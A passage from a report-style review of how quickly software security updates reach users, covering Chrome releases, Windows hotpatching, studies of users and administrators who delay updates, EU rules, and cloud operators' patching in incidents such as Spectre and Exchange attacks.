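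| Branch to general release | 29 days | 22 days |
| Average wait for a change | 43 days | 29 days |
| Longest wait, for a change that just misses a branch | 57 days | 36 days |

Halving the interval between versions therefore shortens the average wait by only about a third. The time between branch and release falls by a week, which is taken from beta testing. Google kept the 13 days between a version's "early stable" release, which it uses to catch problems, and its general release. It seems to have judged that testing with volunteers was easier to cut than watching the finished version in use.

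Urgent security fixes can go out sooner in Chrome's weekly security updates. By August 2026, Google was testing two security releases a week but had not said whether it would continue them, according to TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Frequent releases speed up patching only if each fix goes into the next release. NexusTek's *Microsoft Cut Its Patch Window From 14 Days To 3* describes a Chrome fix that became publicly readable on 7 August 2026 but didn't reach users until 3 September. Attackers used the 27 days to work out the flaw and combined it with a Windows flaw in a ready-made attack kit, which four espionage groups picked up. NexusTek, which sells IT management, was relaying research by the security firm Proofpoint. If this second-hand account is right, the fix took almost four weeks to reach users of a browser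 that was already getting weekly security updates, and customers could have done nothing to speed it up.

Chrome still needs a restart after it downloads an update. If someone restarts the browser every ten days and Google releases fixes weekly, a fix waits an average of 3.5 days for a release and another 5 for the restart, or 8.5 days in total. Restarting every five days would reduce the total to 6 days, whereas doubling the number of releases would reduce it only to 6.75.

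On Macs, a program can keep running after the user closes its last window. Chrome 150 introduced an automatic restart for this situation, since restarting with no windows open doesn't interrupt anything. This doesn't help people who leave dozens of tabs open for weeks, who are presumably among the slowest to update. TechRepublic reports that Google is exploring "dynamic patching" for them, which would replace parts of the browser without a full restart, but Google has given no date for a general release.

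Organizations can still choose the Extended Stable channel, which moves to a new version every eight weeks. Its customers skipped every other version when ordinary versions came out every four weeks, and they skip three out of four now that the interval is two weeks. Google describes the two-week channel as the most secure choice and recommends it for most business users. A company that tests each release may struggle to keep up, because with two security releases a week, a five-day test would still be running when the next release arrived.

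### Hotpatching in Windows

An ordinary Windows update replaces files on the disk, whereas a hotpatch changes the code already running in memory. For an eligible computer, the cycle works as follows:

1. In a baseline month, normally once a quarter, the computer installs a full update and restarts.
2. The next month, Microsoft releases a smaller update built for that baseline.
3. The computer downloads it, and Windows changes the affected code in memory while programs keep running. The fix takes effect at once.
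4. Further hotpatches follow until the next baseline, when the computer has to restart again.

A computer that has missed the latest baseline must install it and restart before it can receive hotpatches. It also needs a recent version of Windows, the right licence and certain security features. Computers that don't meet these requirements still update the old way.

Windows Autopatch turned hotpatching on by default in May 2026. But according to Chris_Tulip, Autopatch still applies any delay that an administrator has set, and an organization's own update policies override the new default. If a company holds back every update for two weeks, its computers will still go unpatched for that long.

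The first summer also had fewer restart-free months than the quarterly cycle would normally give. April was a baseline month, so May and June should both have brought hotpatches. Microsoft announced the June baseline only on 26 May, which left a hospital that had planned its June maintenance around a restart-free update two weeks to find another slot. With the next hotpatch due in August, only two of the first four updates after the change of default would avoid a restart, when customers could have expected three.

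Hotpatching can also make emergency repairs easier to accept. On 13 March 2026, three days after the regular monthly update, Microsoft released an extra hotpatch for a flaw in a tool for managing remote servers. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on the computer of an administrator who connected to a malicious server. The problem affected a limited set of business computers that received hotpatches, so Microsoft could repair them without asking anyone to restart twice in a week.

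In a comment under Chris_Tulip's post, an administrator described a newly set-up Panasonic laptop that failed to install its first hotpatch. Windows suggested reinstalling the whole system, and the standard repair command didn't help. This one case doesn't show how often hotpatches fail, but computers in unusual states are often the last to get an update under any update system.

Microsoft's main evidence for the speed of hotpatching comes from four companies with between 30,000 and 70,000 devices each. All four reported reaching 90% compliance in half the time it took before, without changing their policies. In these reports, a computer counts as compliant only once the update is active, which is the right measure. But Microsoft asked the companies itself, and four satisfied customers may not be typical. Halving the time also helps a company much more if it previously took forty days rather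 than four.

Microsoft's internal IT department reports that 81% of the company's own enrolled devices were compliant within 24 hours of the monthly release and 90% within five days. Compliance reached 95% in less than three weeks, compared with up to nine months previously.

These are very good results for a large organization, but the conditions were favorable. The department had helped design hotpatching, and at the time it had enrolled about 120,000 of the 450,000 devices it planned to include. Only computers that met the technical requirements could join, so the old nine-month figure may include older, harder-to-update machines that the new one excludes.

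If every enrolled computer had the same chance of updating each day, 81% on the first day would have become 96% by the second. Instead, reaching 95% took up to three weeks. The computers left after the first day must have differed from the rest in some way. They may have been unable to install the update, or they may have been switched off or away from the network, where a faster method of installation wouldn't reach them.

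### Business computers after two weeks

Most organizations install updates much more slowly than Microsoft does. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (5 November 2026) reported that fewer than half of sampled enterprise devices had installed an update two weeks after its release. Microsoft had updated more than 90% of its enrolled computers in the same amount of time.

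The Windows Forum figure is second-hand, and servers and computers too old for hotpatching would lower it if the sample included them. It also counts installations, so the share of computers running the fix could be lower still. But the figure fits the older telemetry better than Microsoft's account of its own fleet does, and it dates from six months after hotpatching became the default.

The most likely explanation is that many administrators were still holding updates back, and hotpatching can't shorten a delay that comes before installation. NexusTek reports that Microsoft had until recently considered two weeks a reasonable time for a business to install a monthly update. A company that used the full two weeks would have many unpatched computers on day 13 even if everything went to plan.

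Microsoft has since changed its advice, according to Petri's *Microsoft Urges Faster Windows Update Deployment As AI Accelerates Cyberattacks*. Administrators should now wait less than three days before offering an update to a computer (the deferral period). They should then set an installation deadline of zero or one day and give users at most two more days of grace before a forced restart.

MyITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft's documentation of how a company could apply this advice to successive groups of computers:

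| Group | Deferral | Deadline | Grace period | Longest total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days | None |
| First wider group | 1 day | 0 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Last group | 2 days | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |

If a company follows this plan, every computer that is switched on and connected should be running the update within a week. That is much faster than 200 days, but it leaves very little time for testing, because the first wider group begins one day after the test group and the last group begins a day after that.

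Under the timing model from the previous section, with τ = 5 days, the company would discover 18% of faults in the test group after one day and 33% after two, so most bad updates would reach every group. If automatic monitoring shortens τ to twelve hours, the company would catch 86% of faults after one day and 98% after two. Microsoft's three-day limit therefore makes sense only for faults that show up quickly in crash reports.

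Microsoft sets the defaults, but a business can change them. In the same month as the adoption figure, Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026) promoted maintenance windows for critical devices and a choice between automatic and manual approval for updates. Institutions can use these tools to delay patches, and they are now built into the cloud service that is supposed to speed up patching. Microsoft presumably includes them because large customers would not use the service without them.

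The volume of fixes makes manual approval harder to sustain. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Microsoft repaired 1,093 flaws in November 2026 alone. Because Windows fixes come bundled in a cumulative update, an administrator can't approve only the urgent ones. MyITforum recommends deciding which computers to update first instead, starting with those that face the internet or control other people's access. It adds that programs from other vendors remain the hard part, since they often need separate update tools. A company could therefore meet Microsoft's timetable and still run outdated programs, such as an old document reader.

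### Update speed and prevented attacks

Duebendorfer and Frei conclude that fast updates greatly increase security because attackers can no longer exploit known flaws. This is plausible, and Di Tizio and colleagues' simulation supports it. But version counts can't measure how many attacks an update prevented. Some unpatched computers are never attacked, and others are broken into with a stolen password, which no update would have stopped, or through a flaw that has no fix yet. The Windows half of the attack kit that NexusTek describes had no patch until 8 September, so in August even users who installed every update were exposed to it.

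The share of patched computers can also make an organization look safer than it is. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and each unpatched one has an independent 0.1% chance of a break-in. If half are patched, the chance of at least one break-in is over 99%. If 90% are patched, it is still 63%. The company has to patch about 99% to bring it down to 10%. A worm that spreads between computers may run out of targets well before that, but an intruder who needs only one way in will look for the computers that the update missed. The slow last few percent in Microsoft's figures therefore matter more against such an intruder than the rapid progress on the first day.

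Vendors could measure the benefit of fast updates more directly than they have. When Duebendorfer and Frei wrote, Google's servers were already offering each new version of Chrome to browsers with a set probability, so chance decided which users got it first. Comparing later infections among early and late recipients would give a fair estimate of how much a few days' delay raises the risk. Google would need a reliable way to detect infections, and serious break-ins are rare and often go unnoticed for months. But with hundreds of millions of computers, even a small difference in infection rates should be detectable. A vendor could run the same comparison for crashes to see whether updating sooner causes more of them.

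## Interviews and surveys on why people and administrators refuse updates

Version counts can show that a computer is out of date, but not whether its owner refused the update, forgot about it or thought it was already installed. Researchers have interviewed users and administrators to try to find out. Many of the users avoided security fixes for reasons unrelated to security. Most of the administrators delayed updates even though they understood the risk.

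### How one bad update blocks later ones

*Betrayed by Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014) reports interviews with 37 graduate students who used Windows 7 and had no background in computing. The interviewers asked how each student would react to situations such as a browser prompt to restart in the middle of a task, and whether anything similar had happened to them.

The students feared surprise changes, couldn't tell whether an update was worth the trouble, and saw no reason to update a program that worked. Version 11 of iTunes, Apple's music program, removed a sidebar that many of them used to navigate. One student could no longer manage her old iPod after an iTunes update and began refusing every update to the program. None of the students mentioned security in connection with iTunes, but Apple had fixed 163 flaws in version 10.7 alone.

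Anyone who refused the redesign also missed the security fixes that came after it, because many updates can't be installed without the earlier ones. Vaniea and colleagues found that people who reject one update often reject later ones for the same program out of habit. Vendors could offer security fixes separately from new features, but the researchers warn that this won't help users who can't tell the two apart.

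*Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button* (2026), a study of American election workers, includes a more recent complaint about interface changes. One participant said the screen for closing the polls was a little different every year, which confused people.

### Restarts and other costs

For *Tales of Software Updates*, Vaniea and Rashidi (2016) asked 307 people in the United States for two contrasting stories each about updates and got 592 usable ones. They identified six stages of updating: becoming aware of an update, deciding whether to install it, preparing, installing, troubleshooting, and living with the result. Trouble at any stage can make people less willing to update again. One woman who wanted a new app first had to update her phone's operating system, which meant deleting other apps to make room and going downstairs to plug the phone in.

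Another respondent was in the middle of a paid online task when Windows 8 restarted to install an update. The update took about an hour, and by then the task had expired. The respondent then looked up how to turn off automatic updates, and so gave up later security fixes to avoid another badly timed restart.

Some vendors also used updates to distribute unrelated software. Java updates came with the Ask Toolbar, a browser add-on that some respondents mistook for malicious software.

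Most reluctance was temporary. People delayed or skipped a particular update in 88 stories, but stopped updating altogether in only 25. People who hadn't installed an update were more likely to have read about it beforehand than those who had (47% versus 32%), so some refusals were informed decisions. These numbers don't measure how common each reaction is in general, because the researchers asked for memorable experiences and over a quarter of respondents had worked in technology.

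Some people hesitate to update even though they have rarely or never had a bad experience with an update. Tamanna, Anwar and Stephens (2025) surveyed 48 Windows users for *Security implications of user non-compliance behavior to software updates*. About 70% had rarely or never had a bad experience with an update, but more than three quarters hesitated at least sometimes. Participants said they would update sooner after seeing a program's number of known flaws and a risk score. But the same people answered with and without this information, so they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, and the researchers didn't check whether they then updated.

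### What users think their computers are doing

*Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) checked students' answers against the update settings and logs on their laptops. The 37 students appear to be the same ones as in the iTunes research, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

By default, Windows 7 downloaded updates and installed them at 3 a.m. if the user hadn't already done so. Fourteen students had this setting but thought Windows only told them about updates. In all, 28 of the 37 misunderstood either their settings or when Windows installed their updates.

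The researchers could compare intentions with reality for 35 students:

| Result | Students |
|---|---|
| Updates worked as the student intended | 14 |
| The computer was more secure than the student intended | 12 |
| The computer was less secure than the student intended | 9 |

Two of the twelve wanted automatic updates off but had them on. Six of the nine meant to install updates at a convenient time but rarely did, so Windows eventually installed them. The other three wanted regular updates but had automatic installation turned off.

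Clearer settings would therefore have helped nine students protect themselves and let twelve weaken their protection. The sample is too small to show which group is larger among users in general. If the two groups were equally common, a sample of 21 would split at least this unevenly about two times in three.

The logs also contradicted what 19 of 33 students had said about when they installed updates or wanted to install them, which is a reason for caution about every survey that relies on self-reports. One honest account can show that a restart sometimes leads someone to turn off updates, but measuring how often this happens requires logs from a large, representative sample.

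### Why administrators delay

Tiefenau, Häring and colleagues (2020), in *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources*, interviewed seven administrators at companies with offices in Germany and then surveyed 67 administrators, most of them recruited online. All but one of the 67 agreed that prompt security updates were important. But only 30 said updates reached all their systems within a week, and nine said it took more than a month.

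At some point, 91% of the administrators had delayed updates because of worries about stability, and 88% because of downtime. They typically used three sources of information to judge these risks. Independent online publications, such as news sites and blogs, were the most common source, used by 81%. A vendor's own announcement is often not enough, presumably because administrators want to know how the update affected other people's systems.

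Administrators also worry about blame. One said, "you look like an idiot, when you kill a git server" (the machine that stores a company's program code). Like home users, they deal with bundled updates, and on average they estimated that only 56% of their updates included security fixes.

Making updates less disruptive can lead administrators to install them more often. One administrator moved from version 10 of the Solaris operating system, which needed long downtimes for updates, to version 11, which needed almost none and made updates easy to undo. His organization went from updating three times a year to weekly. This is one person's account, but it suggests that some apparent refusals to update are objections to downtime.

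Forced updates would also eliminate less testing than one might expect. *Not as easy as just update* (2024), a survey of 220 administrators, found that dedicated test environments were less common than earlier research had assumed. Many administrators instead tried a patch on a couple of machines or installed it in stages.

### Where automation stops

Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management*, interviewed 17 people who patched systems for an Australian health agency, some of whom worked for outside IT companies. The interviewees had automated parts of the work but still did the rest by hand.

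| Task | What the software did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding patches | Downloaded them from vendors | Learned about new releases and known faults from calls, mailing lists and forums |
| Assessing risk | Scanned for vulnerable machines | Decided which flaws mattered most to the organization |
| Preparing | Little | Read release notes, changed settings and arranged downtime |
| Installing | Patched about 67% of servers unaided | Supervised another 11% and patched 22% by hand |
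| Checking | Scanned the machines again | Traced faults and decided whether to undo the patch |

The percentages refer to about 1,800 servers. One interviewee planned each month's patching in a spreadsheet with 27 columns. Better tools could take over some of the manual work, such as reading release notes for required settings.

Other tasks need knowledge that no vendor has. An infrastructure manager said that he couldn't automatically shut down a system "in the middle of an ongoing mission", and that a client with four missions under way might refuse a restart. A vendor could install the patch but wouldn't know about the missions. Old systems cause a similar problem, because sometimes only one person knows how to get them working again.

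Several interviewees doubted that software could ever negotiate downtime. They averaged 22 years of experience, so their view deserves weight, but some admitted resisting automated scheduling because they were used to their spreadsheets. Interviews can't show whether a task is impossible to automate or people would just rather keep doing it themselves. All 17 interviewees worked in health care, where downtime is unusually dangerous.

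### Attitudes after the CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 gave administrators a new reason to distrust automatic updates. On the day it happened, John Paul Cunningham, security chief at the identity-security company Silverfort, told Fortune (2024) that companies should stop accepting automatic updates by default and use more discretion. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) uses the outage as its example of a faulty patch and argues that such patches damage trust in the vendor and in patching generally. If so, the outage may have led customers to delay the patches they control, even though a content update they couldn't delay caused it.

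Surveys taken after the CrowdStrike outage are weak evidence that organizations began patching more slowly. The technology company Adaptavist surveyed 400 software professionals in the US, the UK and Germany, according to Intelligent CIO's *CrowdStrike outage marks watershed moment for software engineering*. TechCentral.ie reported Adaptavist's finding that a third of organizations had changed their updating procedures, but those changes could mean either slower patching or better staged rollouts.

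In another survey, of 1,000 IT and business leaders, nearly nine in ten said they now realized they had put security ahead of preparing for disruption (TechCentral.ie's *Executives see another CrowdStrike-level IT outage on the horizon* (2024)). PagerDuty, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for handling outages. Neither result shows that organizations installed patches later than before.

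### Whether forced updates remove refusal

Forced updates work well for people who forget to update. The six students who never found a convenient moment got their updates because Windows eventually forced the installation. Wash and colleagues also cite a finding that 5% of Windows XP computers with Service Pack 1 were fully up to date, compared with 90% of those with Service Pack 2, which installed updates automatically by default. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of automatic updating, because everyone in the second group had already accepted one large update.

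People with a strong reason to refuse an update may look for a way around it. In *Tales of Software Updates*, one respondent's phone was set to install a system update as soon as it connected to Wi-Fi, so the respondent worked out how to stop the updating app. Another, angry that Adobe had disabled an old version of its Flash player, changed the browser's code to keep using it.

Some professionals do the same because their work depends on old software. In *Data Repair* (2026), technicians who recover lost files described keeping Windows 7 for older devices and blocking updates that no longer worked with it. They usually kept these machines off the internet, which protects them from many attacks but also prevents vendors from pushing updates to them.

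Refusal can also be a deliberate delay. At a 2025 meeting on government software security, a participant described waiting between a day and several weeks before applying vendors' updates, to give vendors time to fix a bad release (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026). The example was a setting in pnpm, which programmers use to install other people's code. Delaying updates is safer than blocking them completely, because the fixes in them still get installed.

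None of these studies measured how many people evade forced updates, but a hypothetical example shows how evasion could offset the benefit of forcing them. If 100 customers each postpone a patch for a week, the total exposure is 700 machine-days. If the vendor removes the option to postpone, 90 of them might update immediately while the other ten block updates for good. After 70 days, those ten machines have also been exposed for 700 machine-days, and the total keeps rising with each day and each new flaw. If only one customer in the hundred blocked updates, exposure to the original flaw would take almost two years to reach 700 machine-days.

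### Consent and control

Vaniea and Rashidi argue that users have a right to decide what gets installed on their machines. They add that people with disabilities may need to hold back an update until their accessibility software works with it. Vendors have also sometimes used updates to serve their own interests. The Ask Toolbar is one example, and critics accused Microsoft of using an update to add Windows 10's data collection to Windows 7 and 8.

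The main argument for installing updates without users' consent is that unpatched machines harm other people. Consent also means little when users don't know what they have agreed to. The fourteen students who thought Windows only notified them of updates had neither knowingly accepted automatic installation nor refused it. Wash and colleagues concede that such ignorance may be better for security than understanding, but they warn that people who make few decisions about updates get worse at the ones they still have to make.

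The harm that unpatched machines can do to others is a reason to force security fixes but not new features, since nobody else suffers if someone keeps the old iTunes layout. When vendors bundle both into one update, they can't force the fixes without also forcing the features. Timing is a separate issue. The Australian infrastructure manager's clients needed to be able to postpone a restart more than they needed a right to refuse the patch forever.

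Annex I of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), as reproduced by Danish Standards, requires that product flaws can be fixed through security updates. Where applicable, products must install these updates automatically and reasonably soon unless the user has changed the default, and users must have a simple, obvious way to turn this off. Manufacturers must also notify users of available updates and let them postpone updates temporarily. The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but this requirement applies only from 11 December 2027.

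Having automatic updates on by default should help people who forget to install them, and the opt-out protects those with a good reason to refuse. According to the compliance guide *User Control*, the instructions must also explain how to turn automatic updates off. Windows lets users pause updates for up to 35 days at a time, but this may not count as an easy opt-out, since they have to remember to renew the pause.

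The words "where applicable" allow exceptions. Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that automatic updates aren't always required for components or in some professional and industrial settings, where users wouldn't reasonably expect them. The rule may therefore help least in organizations with the longest institutional delays in patching.

The Act also requires manufacturers to separate security updates from feature updates when feasible, according to Wikiwand's *Cyber Resilience Act*. This could matter more to reluctant users than the opt-out does. With separate updates, a student who disliked the new iTunes could have kept the old layout and still received security fixes, if Apple had kept making them for the old version.

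## Records of cloud and SaaS operators fixing flaws for their customers

Customers of hosted services have no update to refuse, but the operator has to install fixes while people are using the service and can repair only the parts it runs. Cloud companies have published accounts of several emergencies, with dates and lists of the work they left to customers. In most of these accounts, companies describe their own success, so the delays, crashes and unfinished work they admit to are more informative than their general assurances.

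### Repairing a platform while people use it

The simplest method is to replace servers in groups. A large web service runs on many identical servers, and a load balancer divides requests among them. The operator stops sending requests to a few servers, lets them finish their current work, replaces them with patched ones and checks that the new ones work properly before starting on the next group. If the operator replaces 1,000 servers 50 at a time and each group takes half an hour, the job takes ten hours. The operator needs enough spare capacity to do without one group, and no server can hold the only copy of any data.

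A rented virtual machine is harder to replace, because the customer's programs are running in the memory of one physical computer, the host. Live migration moves the virtual machine to a patched host without shutting it down. The hypervisor, the software that divides a host among virtual machines, copies the memory across the network. Programs change the memory during the copying, so the hypervisor keeps recopying the changed parts until little is left to copy. It then pauses the virtual machine, copies the remainder and resumes it on the new host.

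Suppose a virtual machine has 64 GB of memory, the network copies 4 GB a second, and the programs change 0.4 GB a second. The first round of copying takes 16 seconds, during which 6.4 GB changes. Copying that takes 1.6 seconds, and the next round takes 0.16 seconds. That leaves 64 MB, so the final pause lasts about 16 milliseconds. If the programs changed memory as fast as the network could copy it, the amount left to copy would never shrink, and the operator would have to slow the programs down or accept a longer pause.

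An operator can also patch a host in place. Some fixes load into the running hypervisor, much like a hotpatch, while others require restarting the host and everything on it.

Operators can sometimes block attacks before anyone installs a fix. Companies such as Cloudflare run servers that handle requests between websites and their visitors, so one new rule that recognizes an attack can protect thousands of unpatched websites within minutes. The flaw remains, though, and attackers may find a form of the attack that the rule misses or reach the website's own server directly. Changes to filtering can also cause outages, as happened in December 2025 when Cloudflare made one to help block attacks on React, a tool for building websites.

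### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and carrying them out early. In 2017 researchers found that wrong guesses leave traces that a program can use to work out the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read. The resulting attacks became known as Meltdown and Spectre. In a cloud, one customer's virtual machine might have been able to read another customer's passwords.

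The researchers privately warned Intel of the flaws in June 2017, according to The Register's *Amazon* (2018), and the public learned of them only at the start of January 2018. The largest cloud companies patched their hosts in the months between.

| Operator | Before the disclosure on 3 January | Afterwards | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | First fixes in September; protection against all known variants by December | Hosts already done | No restarts, thanks to live migration |
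| Microsoft Azure | Most hosts updated | Automatic restarts from the afternoon of 3 January | Restarts for the remaining virtual machines |
| AWS, Amazon's cloud business | Fixes from December; very few machines still unprotected | All virtual machines protected from one another by the afternoon of 4 January | Some maintenance; a small number of crashes |

Google had the most trouble with one form of Spectre. For several months, the only solution seemed to be turning off some of the processor's features, which slowed many programs considerably. An engineer then devised Retpoline, a way of translating programs into machine instructions so that an attacker can't steer the processor's guesses. Treynor Sloss (2018), in *Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance*, reported that Google received no support tickets about any of these updates, and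 took this as confirmation that they had no material effect on customers' work. But the updates were secret at the time, so a customer whose program ran slightly slower in November had no reason to blame Google.

Microsoft had planned to do its remaining restarts later. Finn's *Azure Schedules Maintenance & Downtime For January 9th* reproduces the notice to customers, which warned that restarts might begin on 9 January. Some customers could choose an earlier time. When the flaws became public on 3 January, Microsoft ended that choice and began restarting the remaining machines at 3:30 p.m. Pacific time that day. It restarted only some of each customer's redundant machines at once, so well-designed systems could stay up. A customer with a single virtual machine had an outage when Microsoft restarted it, even during a change freeze.

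AWS had to undo part of its repair after new microcode, the low-level instructions that Intel supplies for its processors, made a small number of customers' machines crash or behave unpredictably. AWS had finished switching off the parts responsible by 12 January, according to its *Processor Speculative Execution Research Disclosure* (2018). Customers hadn't chosen to install the microcode, but they didn't have to diagnose the fault or remove the microcode themselves. The Register pointed out that cloud customers pay by the hour or second, so a fix that slows their programs raises their bills.

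These records show that large operators can patch enormous fleets before disclosure or within about a day of it, but they had a long head start. Many smaller cloud companies and nearly all organizations with their own servers learned of the flaws from the news. The records can't show how many break-ins the fixes prevented. Microsoft, for example, knew of no attacks on Azure customers that had used the flaws.

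The operators' fixes kept one customer's virtual machine from reading another's memory. Inside a virtual machine, a malicious program could still read other programs' memory until someone patched the operating system. The customer's share of that patching depended on the service, according to the AWS bulletin and Google's *Product Status*.

| Service | What the customer still had to do |
|---|---|
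| AWS Lambda, which runs short pieces of customers' code | Nothing |
| Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs customers' packaged programs, with automatic upgrades on | Nothing, but Google expected to release the fix for one form of Spectre only in early March |
| The same service with automatic upgrades off | Upgrade by hand |
| AWS's managed SQL Server databases | Install a patched version at a time of their choosing |
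| Ordinary virtual machines on either cloud | Patch the operating system and applications |

The database customers could therefore delay a patch for as long as they liked, even inside a managed service. They faced little risk, because AWS ran nothing but one customer's database on each of those machines. An ordinary virtual machine that ran untrusted code faced more risk, and patching it still had to wait for its owner's usual approvals and maintenance windows. In August 2018, some Google customers again had to update or restart their own systems to address L1 Terminal Fault, another processor flaw, according to Google's *Product Status* page.

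### Exchange and SharePoint, hosted and local

Customers can run Microsoft's email server, Exchange, on their own machines or use Exchange Online, which Microsoft runs for them. Microsoft offers SharePoint, its document-sharing product, in the same two ways. When attackers find a flaw in one of these products, the two groups of customers form a comparison that no researcher had to set up.

| Attack | Customer-run servers | Hosted version |
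|---|---|---|
| Exchange, March 2021 | Attackers were using four flaws before Microsoft released fixes on 2 March | Unaffected |
| SharePoint, July 2025 | Attackers got round the fixes of 8 July; Microsoft released better ones on 20 and 21 July | Unaffected |
| Exchange, May 2026 | Attackers used a webmail flaw that had no permanent fix until 9 June | Already protected when the fix came out |
| Exchange, December 2026 | Attackers used another webmail flaw, with no permanent fix as of 7 December | Unaffected |

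Customers who ran their own servers had a lot to do each time. After the SharePoint attacks, they had to install the final patch and also replace their cryptographic keys, because intruders had copied keys that could let them back into a patched server. SharePoint Online customers had to do neither. The webmail flaws of 2026 let an attacker read or send mail as a victim who opened a malicious message in a browser under certain conditions. Zorz (2026), in *Exchange Server OWA zero-day exploited via crafted emails, no patch yet (CVE-2026-145693)*, reports that a Russia-affiliated espionage group used the first of these flaws against governments and companies in the United States and Europe.

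The hosted version fared better in all four cases, but this is weak evidence about patching speed. In each case, attacks began before a complete fix existed, so even a customer who installed every update on the day of release was exposed, and something other than prompt updates must have protected the hosted customers.

The hosted code may never have contained the flaw. Microsoft might also configure its own servers more strictly than customers do, or have blocked the attack in some other way. When Microsoft (2026) released the June fixes, it described Exchange Online customers as "already protected", which could mean any of these things. Microsoft also has staff watching its service around the clock, whereas a small company may take months to notice an intruder, or never notice, so there could be more local victims than anyone has counted.

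Differences in disclosure bias the comparison in favour of hosting. Microsoft has to announce a flaw in customer-run Exchange because customers need to act on it, but it can repair Exchange Online without telling anyone. Each comparison also starts from a flaw in the customer-run product, so the hosted version can only look equally safe or safer. A fair count would include attacks that affected only the hosted service, such as the 2023 attack in which intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read customers' mail.

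Exchange is better evidence of how slowly institutions apply an available fix. Microsoft released a fix for a critical flaw in customer-run Exchange on 11 August 2026. Seventeen days later, Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, estimated that about 85% of the country's customer-run Exchange servers were still vulnerable, and scans found nearly 22,000 unpatched servers worldwide, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 22,000 Microsoft Exchange servers remain exposed to critical security flaw (CVE-2026-62911)* (2026). A working exploit was already circulating. In 2018, AWS and Azure took about a day to finish patching their hosts, although they had done most of the work beforehand.

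Faster approvals wouldn't bring some of these servers up to date, because they ran versions that Microsoft no longer supports. The BSI found that 60% of the Exchange servers it could reach in Germany ran one of these versions, Exchange 2019 or older, according to Cyberdine Systems' *Exchange 2016/2019 ohne Updates*. Between May and October 2026, Microsoft supplied fixes for them only to customers enrolled in an extended-support programme. Cyberdine has an interest in the problem because it sells hosting, but the count comes from the BSI.

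Administrators who waited also had a recent reason to be careful. *Windows Updates Oktober 2026 und Exchange* (Carius, 2026) describes how many Exchange servers stopped working properly after the Windows updates of 13 October 2026. Users couldn't open their webmail, and messages piled up undelivered. Restarting the whole server helped only for some hours.

### Automatic mitigations for servers that customers run

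The 2021 attacks led Microsoft to look for ways to protect Exchange servers whose owners hadn't patched them. On 18 March, 16 days after the fixes came out, Microsoft (2021) updated its antivirus software to block one of the flaws on any Exchange server running the software. This was a content update, so administrators who had left automatic updates on got it without doing anything, but they still needed to install the full patch.

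Later that year Microsoft built a permanent version of the idea into Exchange. According to eSecurity Planet, the Emergency Mitigation service checks with Microsoft every hour, downloads a signed file of instructions and applies them. These mitigations block an attack without repairing the flaw, if necessary by turning a feature off. The service is on by default, but administrators can disable it.

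When attackers began using the first webmail flaw in May 2026, Microsoft had no patch, but it had already applied a mitigation wherever the service was active, according to heise online's *Microsoft Exchange*. NIST's *CVE-2026-42897* (2026) records that US government agencies had until 29 May to apply mitigations or stop using the product. The patch arrived eleven days after that deadline. An agency that had left the service on only had to check that the mitigation was in place to meet the deadline.

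The mitigation restricts which scripts the browser may run by adding an instruction to each webmail page, so the browser should block the attacker's scripts. It doesn't work in Internet Explorer, which ignores the instruction. It also stops users from printing calendars, can hide images inside messages and may set off false alarms in monitoring software. A member of Microsoft's Exchange team acknowledged that some customers were "really hurting" from these side effects.

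Microsoft then made two changes that weakened the service's protection before the next attack. The first was to the digital certificate it uses to sign the instructions. From July 2026, servers without the June update or a later one could still download new mitigations, but Microsoft warned that they would reject the signature and not apply them. The service exists largely to protect customers who patch late, and this change excluded those who were slowest to patch. Microsoft had given a similar warning about servers that were far out of date in *Exchange Emergency Mitigation Service might not work* (2025).

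Microsoft also changed its advice. In June it recommended keeping the webmail mitigation even after installing the patch, but in July it told customers to remove the mitigation once they had installed that month's update, to get rid of the side effects. On 6 December it disclosed the second webmail flaw, which the same mitigation blocks. As a result, some customers who had ignored the July advice were better protected against the new attack than those who had followed it.

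Microsoft announced in *Addressing the Exchange Server December 2026 vulnerability CVE-2026-145693* (2026) that it had switched the mitigation back on automatically. Carius, a German Exchange specialist, tested this the next morning, more than eight hours later, and reported in *Exchange SE Dezember 2026 (ESU1)* (2026) that none of his servers had received it. The file of instructions didn't yet list the newest version of Exchange, and the script for installing the mitigation by hand didn't work for him either. He suspected that the file was slow to copy across Microsoft's network or that someone had forgotten to publish it. His test covered only his own servers on one morning, so it doesn't show how widespread the problem was, and Microsoft may have corrected it within hours. Still, the service had stopped working for servers that were too old, and that morning it also missed some that were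 fully up to date.

Filtering at the network edge would not necessarily have helped. Carius notes that a firewall that requires a login before webmail can't stop this attack, because the malicious message acts on users who have already logged in. The firewall would have to apply Microsoft's own blocking rule. Filtering incoming mail isn't enough either, because a message can reach a mailbox by other routes.

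### Post-quantum encryption by default

Browser makers and edge companies have spread post-quantum encryption to most web requests without asking users to do anything. Much of the web's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. No such computer exists yet, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when one does. Post-quantum encryption relies on other problems, which researchers believe quantum computers can't solve efficiently.

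At the start of an encrypted connection, the browser and the server agree on a secret key using a method they both support. They can use a post-quantum method if both support one, and otherwise they normally fall back on an older method. A browser maker can therefore turn on the new method without waiting for every website. Cloudflare has post-quantum key agreement on by default for all the websites it serves, and its *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* tracks the spread of the technology. Cloudflare uses X25519MLKEM768, which combines an older method with a post-quantum one. An attacker has to break both, so the connection would keep its earlier protection if the newer method turned out to be weak.

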